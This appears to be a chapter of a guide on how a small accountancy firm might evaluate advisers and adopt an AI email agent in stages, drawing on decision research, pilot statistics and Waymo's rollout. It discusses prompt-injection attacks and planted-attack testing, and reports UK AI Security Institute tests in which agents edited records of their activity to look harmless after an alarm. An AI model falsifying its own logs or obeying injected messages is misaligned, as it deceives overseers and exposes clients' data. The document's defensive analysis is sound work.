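Agreement with an adviser can also mislead. *The Role of Decision Confidence in Advice-Taking and Trust Formation* (2021) found that people's trust in advisers became distorted when the advisers' errors were correlated with their own. Partners who liked the agent's demonstration may trust a colleague because that colleague liked it too.

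These experiments were very different from a firm choosing software. In 111 of the 129 samples, people dealt with the adviser through a computer, and many estimated things like prices or distances. The results are good evidence that people generally tend to undervalue advice, but they can't predict how much a particular partner will listen to a consultant she has paid.

### When an adviser declares an interest

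Consultants who earn commission from vendors often disclose it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested whether disclosure protects people. The study used 146 students and six jars of coins, according to *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy*. Some students guessed the value of each jar after a limited look, and earned more for accurate guesses. Others could study the jars closely and advised the guessers. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was high. Only some of the guessers learned that their adviser wanted a high figure.

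Advisers exaggerated more when their conflict of interest was disclosed, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. Cain explains in his dissertation that an adviser may feel morally free to exaggerate once the client "has been warned", or may exaggerate to offset the discount she expects the client to apply. A client may also feel pressure to go along with the adviser's interest once everyone knows about it.

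Discounting a claim is also hard. Cain describes an experiment in which people added 400 to the last three digits of their phone number, treated the result as a year, and then estimated when Attila the Hun was defeated in Europe. Their estimates rose and fell with their phone numbers. A vendor's claim of "zero successful attacks" could similarly influence even partners who know they should discount it.

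Experiments have given mixed results on how general this is, and Decision Science News' *Honesty, No longer the best policy?* reports that the researchers cautioned against generalising. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, note that feedback, sanctions or professional norms reduced the harm in some experiments, but answer that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. Real advisers are often biased without knowing it. Moore concluded that people should try to eliminate conflicts, not just disclose them. The partners could do that by paying the consultant a fixed fee, with no commission and no contract to install the agent afterwards.

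### Which messengers persuade

Even an honest expert may fail to convince people. *Social Learning and Incentives for Experimentation and Communication* (BenYishay and Mobarak, 2019) describes a large field experiment in Malawi in which either government advisers or farmers from the village taught new farming methods. Some of these messengers were offered small rewards for results. Farmers seemed most convinced by people who belonged to the same groups as they did or farmed under similar conditions. The rewards made messengers more likely to try the methods themselves and put effort into explaining them.

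By analogy, an accountant from another small firm may persuade the partners more than a security specialist would. She knows what their work is like and can describe the agent's ordinary mistakes. But she has probably never seen a serious attack on it, so she knows much more about the benefits than about the rare losses. Paying messengers when others adopt a method does little harm if the method is good, but it gives an adviser a reason to recommend adoption when the question is whether to adopt at all. The partners can instead pay an adviser for time spent testing, whatever she concludes.

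### Advisers inside the organisation

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows what close knowledge of the adopter's work can contribute. The researchers spent 14 months in a university's security operations centre, where staff examine alerts about possible intrusions. Two doctoral students worked regular shifts as analysts and built an AI agent to help with the alerts. The agent could read data but not change any system. It gathered evidence and drafted a report, and an analyst made the final decision.

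The analysts hardly used the tool for the first four weeks, because it presented its findings as text and they couldn't tell a real result from an invented one without repeating the search. The researchers then made it attach screenshots of the original sources. In the last four weeks of the data, analysts used it for 47.9% of the centre's tickets (the records of individual alerts). The tool became more useful because its evidence was now easy to check, while its analysis had stayed much the same.

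Six analysts reused at least some of the agent's text in 91% of 108 tickets, but agreed with its verdict in 67% and kept its recommendation in 69%. They often knew something that the agent couldn't look up. For example, the agent was unsure about alerts involving a service that makes a private computer reachable from the internet, but the analysts knew that using this service was normal among students. The agent also once invented a suspicious web address, and an analyst discovered this only by asking where it had come from.

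The study supports accepting evidence that can be checked while still questioning the conclusion, which is a sensible way to treat any adviser, human or artificial. It doesn't establish that the agent's advice was accurate. The analysts chose which tickets to give it and saw its reasoning before deciding, and the researchers were evaluating a tool they had built. The comparison over time is rough because only three tickets came before the screenshots. One analyst eventually said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." That may reflect well-earned trust, but it could also be the start of the inattention seen among people who approve an agent's actions.

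### Copied and outdated advice

Advisers often draw on the same vendor documents, test results and news reports, so five advisers who agree may provide no more evidence than one. Adopters also copy one another. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed how copying can spread an error even when everyone reasons well.

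In a simple version of their model, firms decide one after another whether to adopt an agent. Each has a private hint that is right 70% of the time, and sees what earlier firms chose but not their hints. A firm follows its own hint when the evidence is evenly balanced. If the first two firms adopt, the third should adopt even if its own hint is unfavourable, because two hints outweigh one. Its choice then reveals nothing about its hint, so the fourth firm is in the same position and also adopts. This pattern is called an information cascade. If the first two firms choose differently, their hints cancel out and the process starts again.

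The chance that everyone ends up making the wrong choice is 0.3² / (0.3² + 0.7²), or about 16%. If 25 firms pooled their hints and followed the majority, they would be wrong less than 2% of the time. The accountancy firm therefore learns little from hearing that dozens of similar firms use an agent, and more from asking a few of them what they saw before deciding and what has happened since. One well-publicised failure can reverse a cascade, but by then the firms may already have given the agent access to their mail.

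Good advice can also become outdated without anyone noticing. A vendor may switch to a cheaper model, add a tool or change a default setting. Trout and colleagues also estimate that the length of task agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, and they expect new uses and vulnerabilities to appear on a similar timescale. A consultant's report should therefore name the model, settings and permissions examined, and the partners should ask again if any of them changes. Observation can't confirm that an agent is safe, so no consultant can certify that the risk is zero, and the partners have reason to look for another adviser if theirs offers to.

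### What outside audits cover

The value of an audit depends on what the auditor examined. A SOC 2 report, common among software companies, covers a company's controls over its service, such as how it protects customers' data. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard, covers how an organisation manages its AI systems. Either can be worth having, but neither certifies that a particular agent will resist a misleading email.

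Trout and colleagues want advisory bodies to write detailed standards for agents and to set up accreditation for outside auditors. Insurers could then consider which standards a customer had been audited against, and require regular tests and simulated attacks. They cite Underwriters Laboratories as a precedent, which insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the new dangers of electricity. Their call for accreditation suggests that a buyer can't yet assume two auditors of agents do comparable work.

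Audits of the companies that develop AI models are also beginning. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that, according to the White House, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies may have chosen their auditors before those standards exist. These commitments could make the developers' safety claims more reliable, but they don't cover the accountancy firm's permissions or the small vendor that builds a mail agent on one of these companies' models.

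Accountants know why an auditor's independence matters. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, failed to correct or expose hundreds of millions of dollars in overstated profits. Cain points out that auditors in this and other scandals had conflicts of interest, perhaps most importantly because they sold consulting to the companies they audited. Partners who receive an audit report on an agent can ask whether its author also sells advice on passing audits to the agent's vendor.

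### Questions for an adviser

- **What did you test yourself, and what are you repeating?** An opinion copied from another adviser adds nothing to the original, as Goldman's calculation shows.
- **How do you answer someone who disagrees with you?** An adviser who can't address the main objection may know less than he appears to, though a fluent answer proves little.
- **Who pays you, and does the amount depend on our decision?** In the coin-jar experiment, disclosing a conflict made the advice worse, so the partners should prefer an adviser without one.
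- **Can you show us the evidence?** The analysts in the operations centre began to use their agent in earnest once they could see its sources.
- **What do you know about our work, and what should we tell you?** Those analysts often corrected the agent because they knew what was normal at their university.
- **What do you expect to go wrong in the first three months?** The partners can check such a prediction much sooner than a general assurance of safety, and it gives the adviser a track record.
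- **What chance of serious harm remains, and how sure are you?** The partners should write down their own estimate first, so that they can see whether they have moved less than halfway towards a better-informed one.
- **Which model, settings and permissions does your advice cover, and when does it expire?** An answer that was right in July may not apply to the product the vendor supplies in December.
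- **Did anyone try to mislead this agent, or did you examine only the company's procedures?** This question is for an auditor, whose certificate may cover the vendor's management without covering the agent's resistance to attack.

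## Adopting in stages

An adviser's estimate may be wrong, but the accountancy firm's partners can limit the harm from an error by adopting the agent in stages. Six national agencies recommend this approach in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They advise organisations to evaluate an agent continuously and use the results to decide when to extend or withdraw its access.

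### A plan for the accountancy firm

The partners should first settle who is responsible for what. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wants an organisation to know before deployment who owns the agent, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. The partners should also write down the stop conditions then, because they will be tempted to relax them once the agent is saving time. The thresholds below are examples.

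| Stage | What the agent can do | Enter when | Stop when | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Test data | Use all its tools in a copy of the mailbox with invented clients | One partner owns the risk and another can switch the agent off | It reaches anything outside the test account | Delete the account |
| 2. Read-only | Read real mail and suggest where to file it | In the test, software blocked every attempt to send, delete or browse | Client data appears outside the mailbox | Revoke the login, ask the vendor to delete its copies |
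| 3. Drafts | Write replies that a person sends | Its filing suggestions are as accurate as the staff's own | Staff send two of the faulty drafts that a partner plants each week | Staff write the replies |
| 4. Limited sending | Send acknowledgements and appointment times to existing clients | Fewer than five of the last 1,000 such drafts needed correcting, and 90 varied planted attacks failed | A message reaches the wrong person, or the vendor changes the model | Withdraw permission to send |
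| 5. Wider access | Gain one further ability at a time | There is new evidence about attacks on that ability, and the insurer has confirmed cover in writing | The new ability causes any loss above a set amount | Withdraw that ability and change the passwords it used |

During the test stage, the agent should run on a computer without saved passwords, so it can't find a forgotten key as the PocketOS agent did. Because the clients in this stage are invented, the partners can switch on every tool, including sending, and see what a successful attack would do without harming real ones.

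Giving the agent real mail is the first step that the firm can't fully undo. A partner can revoke the login in a minute, but by then the vendor's computers have processed clients' messages, and the firm can only ask the vendor to delete them. So the partners should tell clients about the agent before it reads their mail, not when it starts answering them. They also need to check whether a "read-only" agent can still open web pages, because it could then leak a client's details by putting them in the address of a page it loads.

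The drafting stage relies on staff to read the drafts, and the partners can measure whether they do. Each week a partner plants a draft containing a fault, such as another client's name, and notes whether anyone catches it. Anthropic used the same method when it planted dangerous commands among its testers' approval prompts.

Software outside the model should enforce the limits on sending. It could let the agent send up to 20 messages a day, with fixed wording and no attachments, and only to addresses already on the client list. It could also hold each message for ten minutes so that someone can cancel it. A misled agent could then give a client the wrong appointment, but it couldn't send anyone a tax return.

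The partners may never grant the agent some abilities, such as changing a supplier's bank details. Returning from a later stage to an earlier one requires people who can take over the agent's work. If the bookkeeper who used to answer the mail has left, the partners can still withdraw the agent's permissions, but they may have nobody to write the replies.

### Less exposure and more information

Adopting in stages reduces what the firm can lose while it knows little about the agent. In the worked example, the agent that sends replies is worth $2,240 a year more to the firm than the one that drafts them, so three months of drafting costs $560 if the partners' estimates are right. If 20% of attacks would succeed instead of the 2% they assumed, those three months would save about $7,340. Drafting for a quarter is therefore worthwhile on average if the partners see more than about a 7% chance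 that the rate is 20%.

Besides limiting risk, staging gives the partners information for their next decision. Unless they learn something new, the same calculation will give the same answer every quarter. If the agent sits unused for three months, the firm takes no risk but the partners learn nothing. They would learn a lot by giving it full access from the first day, but at great risk.

Each stage should therefore give the partners evidence about the danger that the next stage adds. Months of drafting show how good the drafts are but give almost no evidence of whether a stranger could make the agent send a client's records, which the planted attacks are meant to test.

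### When a step cannot be undone

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied whether to develop wild land whose value if left alone is still unknown. Land left alone can be developed later, but development is irreversible. They showed that if better information is coming, even a decision-maker who cares only about average outcomes should count the lost option to preserve the land as a reason against developing now.

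Suppose the vendor offers a better agent if the firm uploads ten years of client mail, which the firm could never get back. The partners think there is a 70% chance that the vendor will look after the mail well, in which case the upload would be worth $4,000 a year. Otherwise it would cost the firm $6,000 a year. The partners are planning two years ahead, and an audit report due in a year will settle whether the vendor looks after the mail well.

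- **Upload now.** The average gain is 0.7 × $4,000 − 0.3 × $6,000, or $1,000 a year, which makes $2,000 over the two years.
- **Wait for the report.** The firm gains nothing in the first year. In the second, it uploads only if the news is good, for an average gain of 0.7 × $4,000, or $2,800.
- **Upload now, if the firm could withdraw the records.** The firm would gain $1,000 on average in the first year and $2,800 in the second, or $3,800 in all.

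Waiting is better by $800, although uploading now looked profitable. The only reason to wait is that the firm cannot withdraw the records once it has uploaded them, and if it could, it should start at once.

Permission to send is different, because the partners can withdraw it at any time. But they can't reverse a disclosure that happens while the permission is in force. If warning signs came before the damage, the partners could grant permission early and withdraw it in time. With prompt injection, the first sign may be the disclosure itself, and then the argument for waiting is almost as strong as it is for the upload.

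The argument also depends on the information arriving whether or not the firm acts, as the audit report does. If the only way to learn about an agent is to use it, someone has to adopt it before that information is available.

### Letting other firms go first

*Strategic Experimentation*, by Patrick Bolton and Christopher Harris (1999), models several people who repeatedly choose between a safe option with a known return and a risky one with an unknown return, and who can all see each other's results. Each person tries the risky option too little, because whoever tries it bears the whole loss from a bad result while everyone shares the information.

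Suppose a careful trial costs an accountancy firm $3,000 in staff time and consultant's fees, and its results are worth $2,000 to each of ten similar firms. The trial would be worth $20,000 to the group, but no firm would run it alone. If the results were worth $4,000 to each firm, any of them would gain $1,000 by running the trial but $4,000 by letting another firm do it, so all ten might wait for each other.

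Bolton and Harris also found a reason to go first. A good result encourages others to experiment, and the first firm can learn from their results. This weakens the temptation to wait but doesn't remove it.

The ten firms could instead share the cost, at $300 each, perhaps through a professional body. They would have to share their results, including failures, which firms are reluctant to disclose. Knowing only who has adopted the agent would help little, because some firms may just be copying others. Waiting for others is reasonable for a single small firm with a lot to lose, but its partners should find out whether anybody is running a trial that resembles their own work.

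### What a clean pilot proves

Suppose the firm receives 20,000 messages a year, and the agent handles 5,000 of them in a three-month pilot without an incident. By the rule of three, the incident rate could still be as high as 3 in 5,000, or 0.06%, which would mean up to 12 incidents a year. To confirm a rate below 1 in 10,000, the firm would need about 30,000 messages without an incident, or 18 months of mail. Even a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean two incidents a year.

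The attack that accounts for most of the firm's expected loss is much rarer than that. The partners assumed two attempts a year, each with a 2% chance of success, or 0.04 successful attacks a year. At 20,000 messages a year, that is one in every 500,000 messages. To confirm a rate that low, the firm would need 1.5 million clean messages, which would take 75 years.

Three months of mail would contain an average of only 0.5 attacks. If attacks arrive at random, the chance that none arrives during the pilot is e^−0.5, or about 61%. An agent that obeyed every attacker would therefore pass the pilot more often than not.

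A clean pilot should barely change the partners' estimate of how often attacks succeed. Suppose they think success rates of 0.2% and 20% are equally likely. The chance of a clean pilot is 99.9% at the lower rate and 90.5% at the higher one, so a clean pilot should reduce their probability for the higher rate only from 50% to about 48%.

The pilot is much better at measuring things that happen often:

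- **The benefit.** Three months of timesheets show how many hours the agent saves, which the partners had only guessed.
- **Ordinary errors.** If the agent misfiles 25 of the 5,000 messages, the rate is 0.5%, and the true figure probably lies between about 0.3% and 0.7%.
- **Faulty configuration.** A wrong setting that affects one message in 1,000 has a 99% chance of showing up at least once.

A pilot is worth running to find out whether the agent saves time, since one that saves no time isn't worth any risk. But to learn about attacks, the firm has to stage them. In the worked example, the sending agent is the better choice only if fewer than about 3.3% of attacks succeed. At two attempts a year, ruling out a higher rate by watching real mail would take about 45 years. In the test stage, about 90 planted attacks without a success would rule it out, provided that the attacks were independent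 and resembled real ones. The firm could pay an outsider to write varied attacks and revise them after seeing how the agent responds.

Pooling results helps with ordinary errors more than with attacks. If ten firms each ran a clean pilot of 5,000 messages with the same agent and settings, the upper limit on the incident rate would fall to 0.006%, or about one incident a year for each firm. But the ten pilots together would contain only about five real attacks on average. Even if each attack had a 20% chance of success, there would be a 37% chance that none succeeded.

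### Why a pilot can mislead

These calculations assume that the year after the pilot will resemble the pilot, which is often untrue.

Attackers tend to arrive after a product becomes popular, because a tool with few users isn't worth their effort. A firm that began a two-month pilot of OpenClaw at its release in November 2025 would have finished before researchers found hundreds of malicious add-ons in February. Attacks could also become more frequent when the firm lets the agent send automatic replies, because anyone who writes in may then notice an agent that was hard to detect while it only read and drafted. Attacks are more dangerous at that stage too. A pilot in August would miss the rush before a tax deadline, when staff are tired and a fake message from the tax office looks normal.

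Supervision also loosens over time. Experienced users of Claude Code are less likely to approve each step individually, though they interrupt more often. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that the longest unsupervised sessions had grown to more than forty minutes. Trust can grow much faster than the evidence that justifies it. In *A sane but extremely bull case on OpenClaw (Clawdbot)*, Wang describes how each new permission proved useful and how "the value accumulated faster than my caution could keep up".

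Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, calls this "Normalization of Deviance" and expects people to take bigger and bigger risks until something terrible happens. The phrase comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers and managers came to accept damaged seals as normal because earlier flights had returned safely with them. An office can similarly conclude, after a pilot without incidents, that it no longer needs to check the drafts.

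The vendor may change the model, and the clean record would then be for a product the firm no longer uses. Anthropic alone released at least four models between July and November 2026. At that rate, an agent that always ran on the newest one would never complete 18 months on the same model. The partners can ask the vendor to keep them on one version for the length of the pilot and to give notice before a change. If the model does change, they should repeat the planted attacks, which takes days, and restart the count of clean messages from zero.

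The agent's own records may also be unreliable. *Cyber roundup* (2026), from ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which agents edited records of their earlier activity to make it look harmless after someone raised an alarm. The testers had switched off the usual safeguards and left the agents free to use the internet, so the tests are poor evidence of how often an office agent would do this. Still, the six agencies' advice to keep logs where the agent can't write to them takes little effort to follow.

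### Should an organisation keep to low-risk tasks?

CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency that co-wrote the six-agency guidance, announced it on 1 May 2026. The guidance recommends adopting agents in stages and limits them to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It also advises organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security practices, tests and standards mature. Taken literally, the limit on tasks would keep the accountancy firm's agent away from client mail at every stage.

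Critics object that staged adoption gives up most of the benefit. Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Agentic AI Transition in Organizations*, argue that companies which stick to low-risk tools underinvest in the larger gains from automating whole processes. McKinsey's *One year of agentic AI* suggests that agents help most with varied work and could add more complexity and uncertainty than value in standardised, predictable work. Standardised tasks often look safest. Wang compares his agent to a human assistant who needs his credit card and passport details to do her job, and writes that "the help and the risk are inseparable". He says the gain from loosening his limits was "10x, not 10%".

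The critics' evidence is weaker than their argument. Some of Bandara's co-authors work for companies that build agents, McKinsey sells advice on adopting them, and Wang's tenfold gain is one enthusiast's impression. Wang's own practice is also more cautious than the slogan. He takes a very large risk by letting the agent read his text messages, including login codes, and log in to his bank. But he runs it on a separate computer, keeps it off social networks, hasn't given it his email, and lets it send a text only with his approval. Many of the gains he lists, such as calendar entries, price alerts and a list of what is in his freezer, involve no irreversible action.

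Bandara and colleagues' most detailed example is similar. Staff at small tourism firms used to read booking emails, check which activities and vehicles were free, and compile a daily plan. Agents now do this and save the plan in a shared folder for a person to review. The agents still read emails from strangers, so a false booking could spoil a plan, but in this process they don't write to customers. In the accountancy firm's worked example, an agent that only drafts brings about 70% of the net gain of one that sends.

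The agencies have since partly answered the objection. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised starting with lower-risk uses and allowing more autonomy "only as confidence and assurance measures mature". According to DIGIT, the NCSC's August advice is that organisations should decide how much autonomy an agent needs and how much risk they will accept before they choose safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* notes that this advice is interim and that formal guidance will replace it. Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*, a law firm's summary of the May document, suggests weighing that document against business priorities and the organisation's risk tolerance.

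A "low-risk only" rule is sensible for a power station but probably too strict for an office to keep permanently. The partners could instead ask whether they can undo the worst thing the agent could do with a given permission. Filing an invoice passes that test, and so does drafting a reply if somebody reads it before it is sent. Reading client mail doesn't quite pass, so a firm that allows it is departing from the guidance and should record that as an accepted risk.

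### Staged rollouts in practice

*Making Sense of AI Agents Hype* (Su, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) analysed 138 conference talks by practitioners and found that teams building agents increasingly followed playbooks for staged rollout. They started with simple tasks, gradually gave the agent more autonomy, tested thoroughly and drew on feedback from live use. Errors, invented answers and delays had damaged users' confidence, and some projects had failed because they didn't meet a business need.

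The talks date from September 2024 to September 2025, before the strongest current models were released. Companies also seldom send speakers to describe projects they abandoned. A language model extracted the findings, and other models and some of the researchers checked them. The study is good evidence that staging is common, but it doesn't establish that staged projects have fewer incidents.

Anthropic made wider access to its browser extension, which lets Claude operate web pages, conditional on measured security. It first offered the extension as a limited preview, then opened it to every subscriber on one of its plans after improving the safeguards. With Claude Opus 4.5, the new safeguards cut an adaptive attacker's success rate from 7.6% to 1.4%. Anthropic widened access while stating that a rate of about 1% "still represents meaningful risk".

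A developer can also stage a release by limiting who gets the product. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because its hacking ability had improved sharply, and gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found that the model had become much better at exploiting software flaws, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. In June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Filters of this kind later let attacks through in Gray Swan's coding tests.

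In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that, as an experiment, the company would itself wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, meaning work on making models more capable. The delay limits what a flawed model could affect in its first two weeks. Anthropic will learn very little from it, however, unless its staff use the model heavily for other work in that time. A million monitored responses without a serious incident would put the upper limit on the rate of such incidents at about three in a million, a much lower limit than a small firm could establish in two weeks.

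### Waymo's freeways

Waymo introduced its driverless taxis in stages. It began with a human driver ready to take over, then removed the driver in one area near Phoenix, expanded to other cities, and began carrying ordinary passengers on freeways only in late 2025. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026) reports that, over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, Waymo found its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The analysis is Waymo's own, but it compares the cars with the human drivers they replace rather than with a perfect safety record.

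Even this record is too short to assess the rarest harm. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that they kill no more often than human drivers do. Their calculation uses the same logic as the rule of three. Waymo needed years and a large fleet to cover that distance.

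The average is also a poor guide to unusual situations. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and no car crashed. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, so any conditions it had set for resuming after the first pause evidently didn't cover this case.

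Waymo could give up freeways, the newest and riskiest part of its service, and keep the rest because it had added them as a separate step. A week later its cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. The accountancy firm's plan would similarly let it withdraw the agent's permission to send and keep using it for drafts. But a regulator forced Waymo off freeways in California, and the firm's partners probably can't count on anyone outside the firm to step in. They will have to enforce their own stop conditions, perhaps in a month when the agent is saving them a lot of time.
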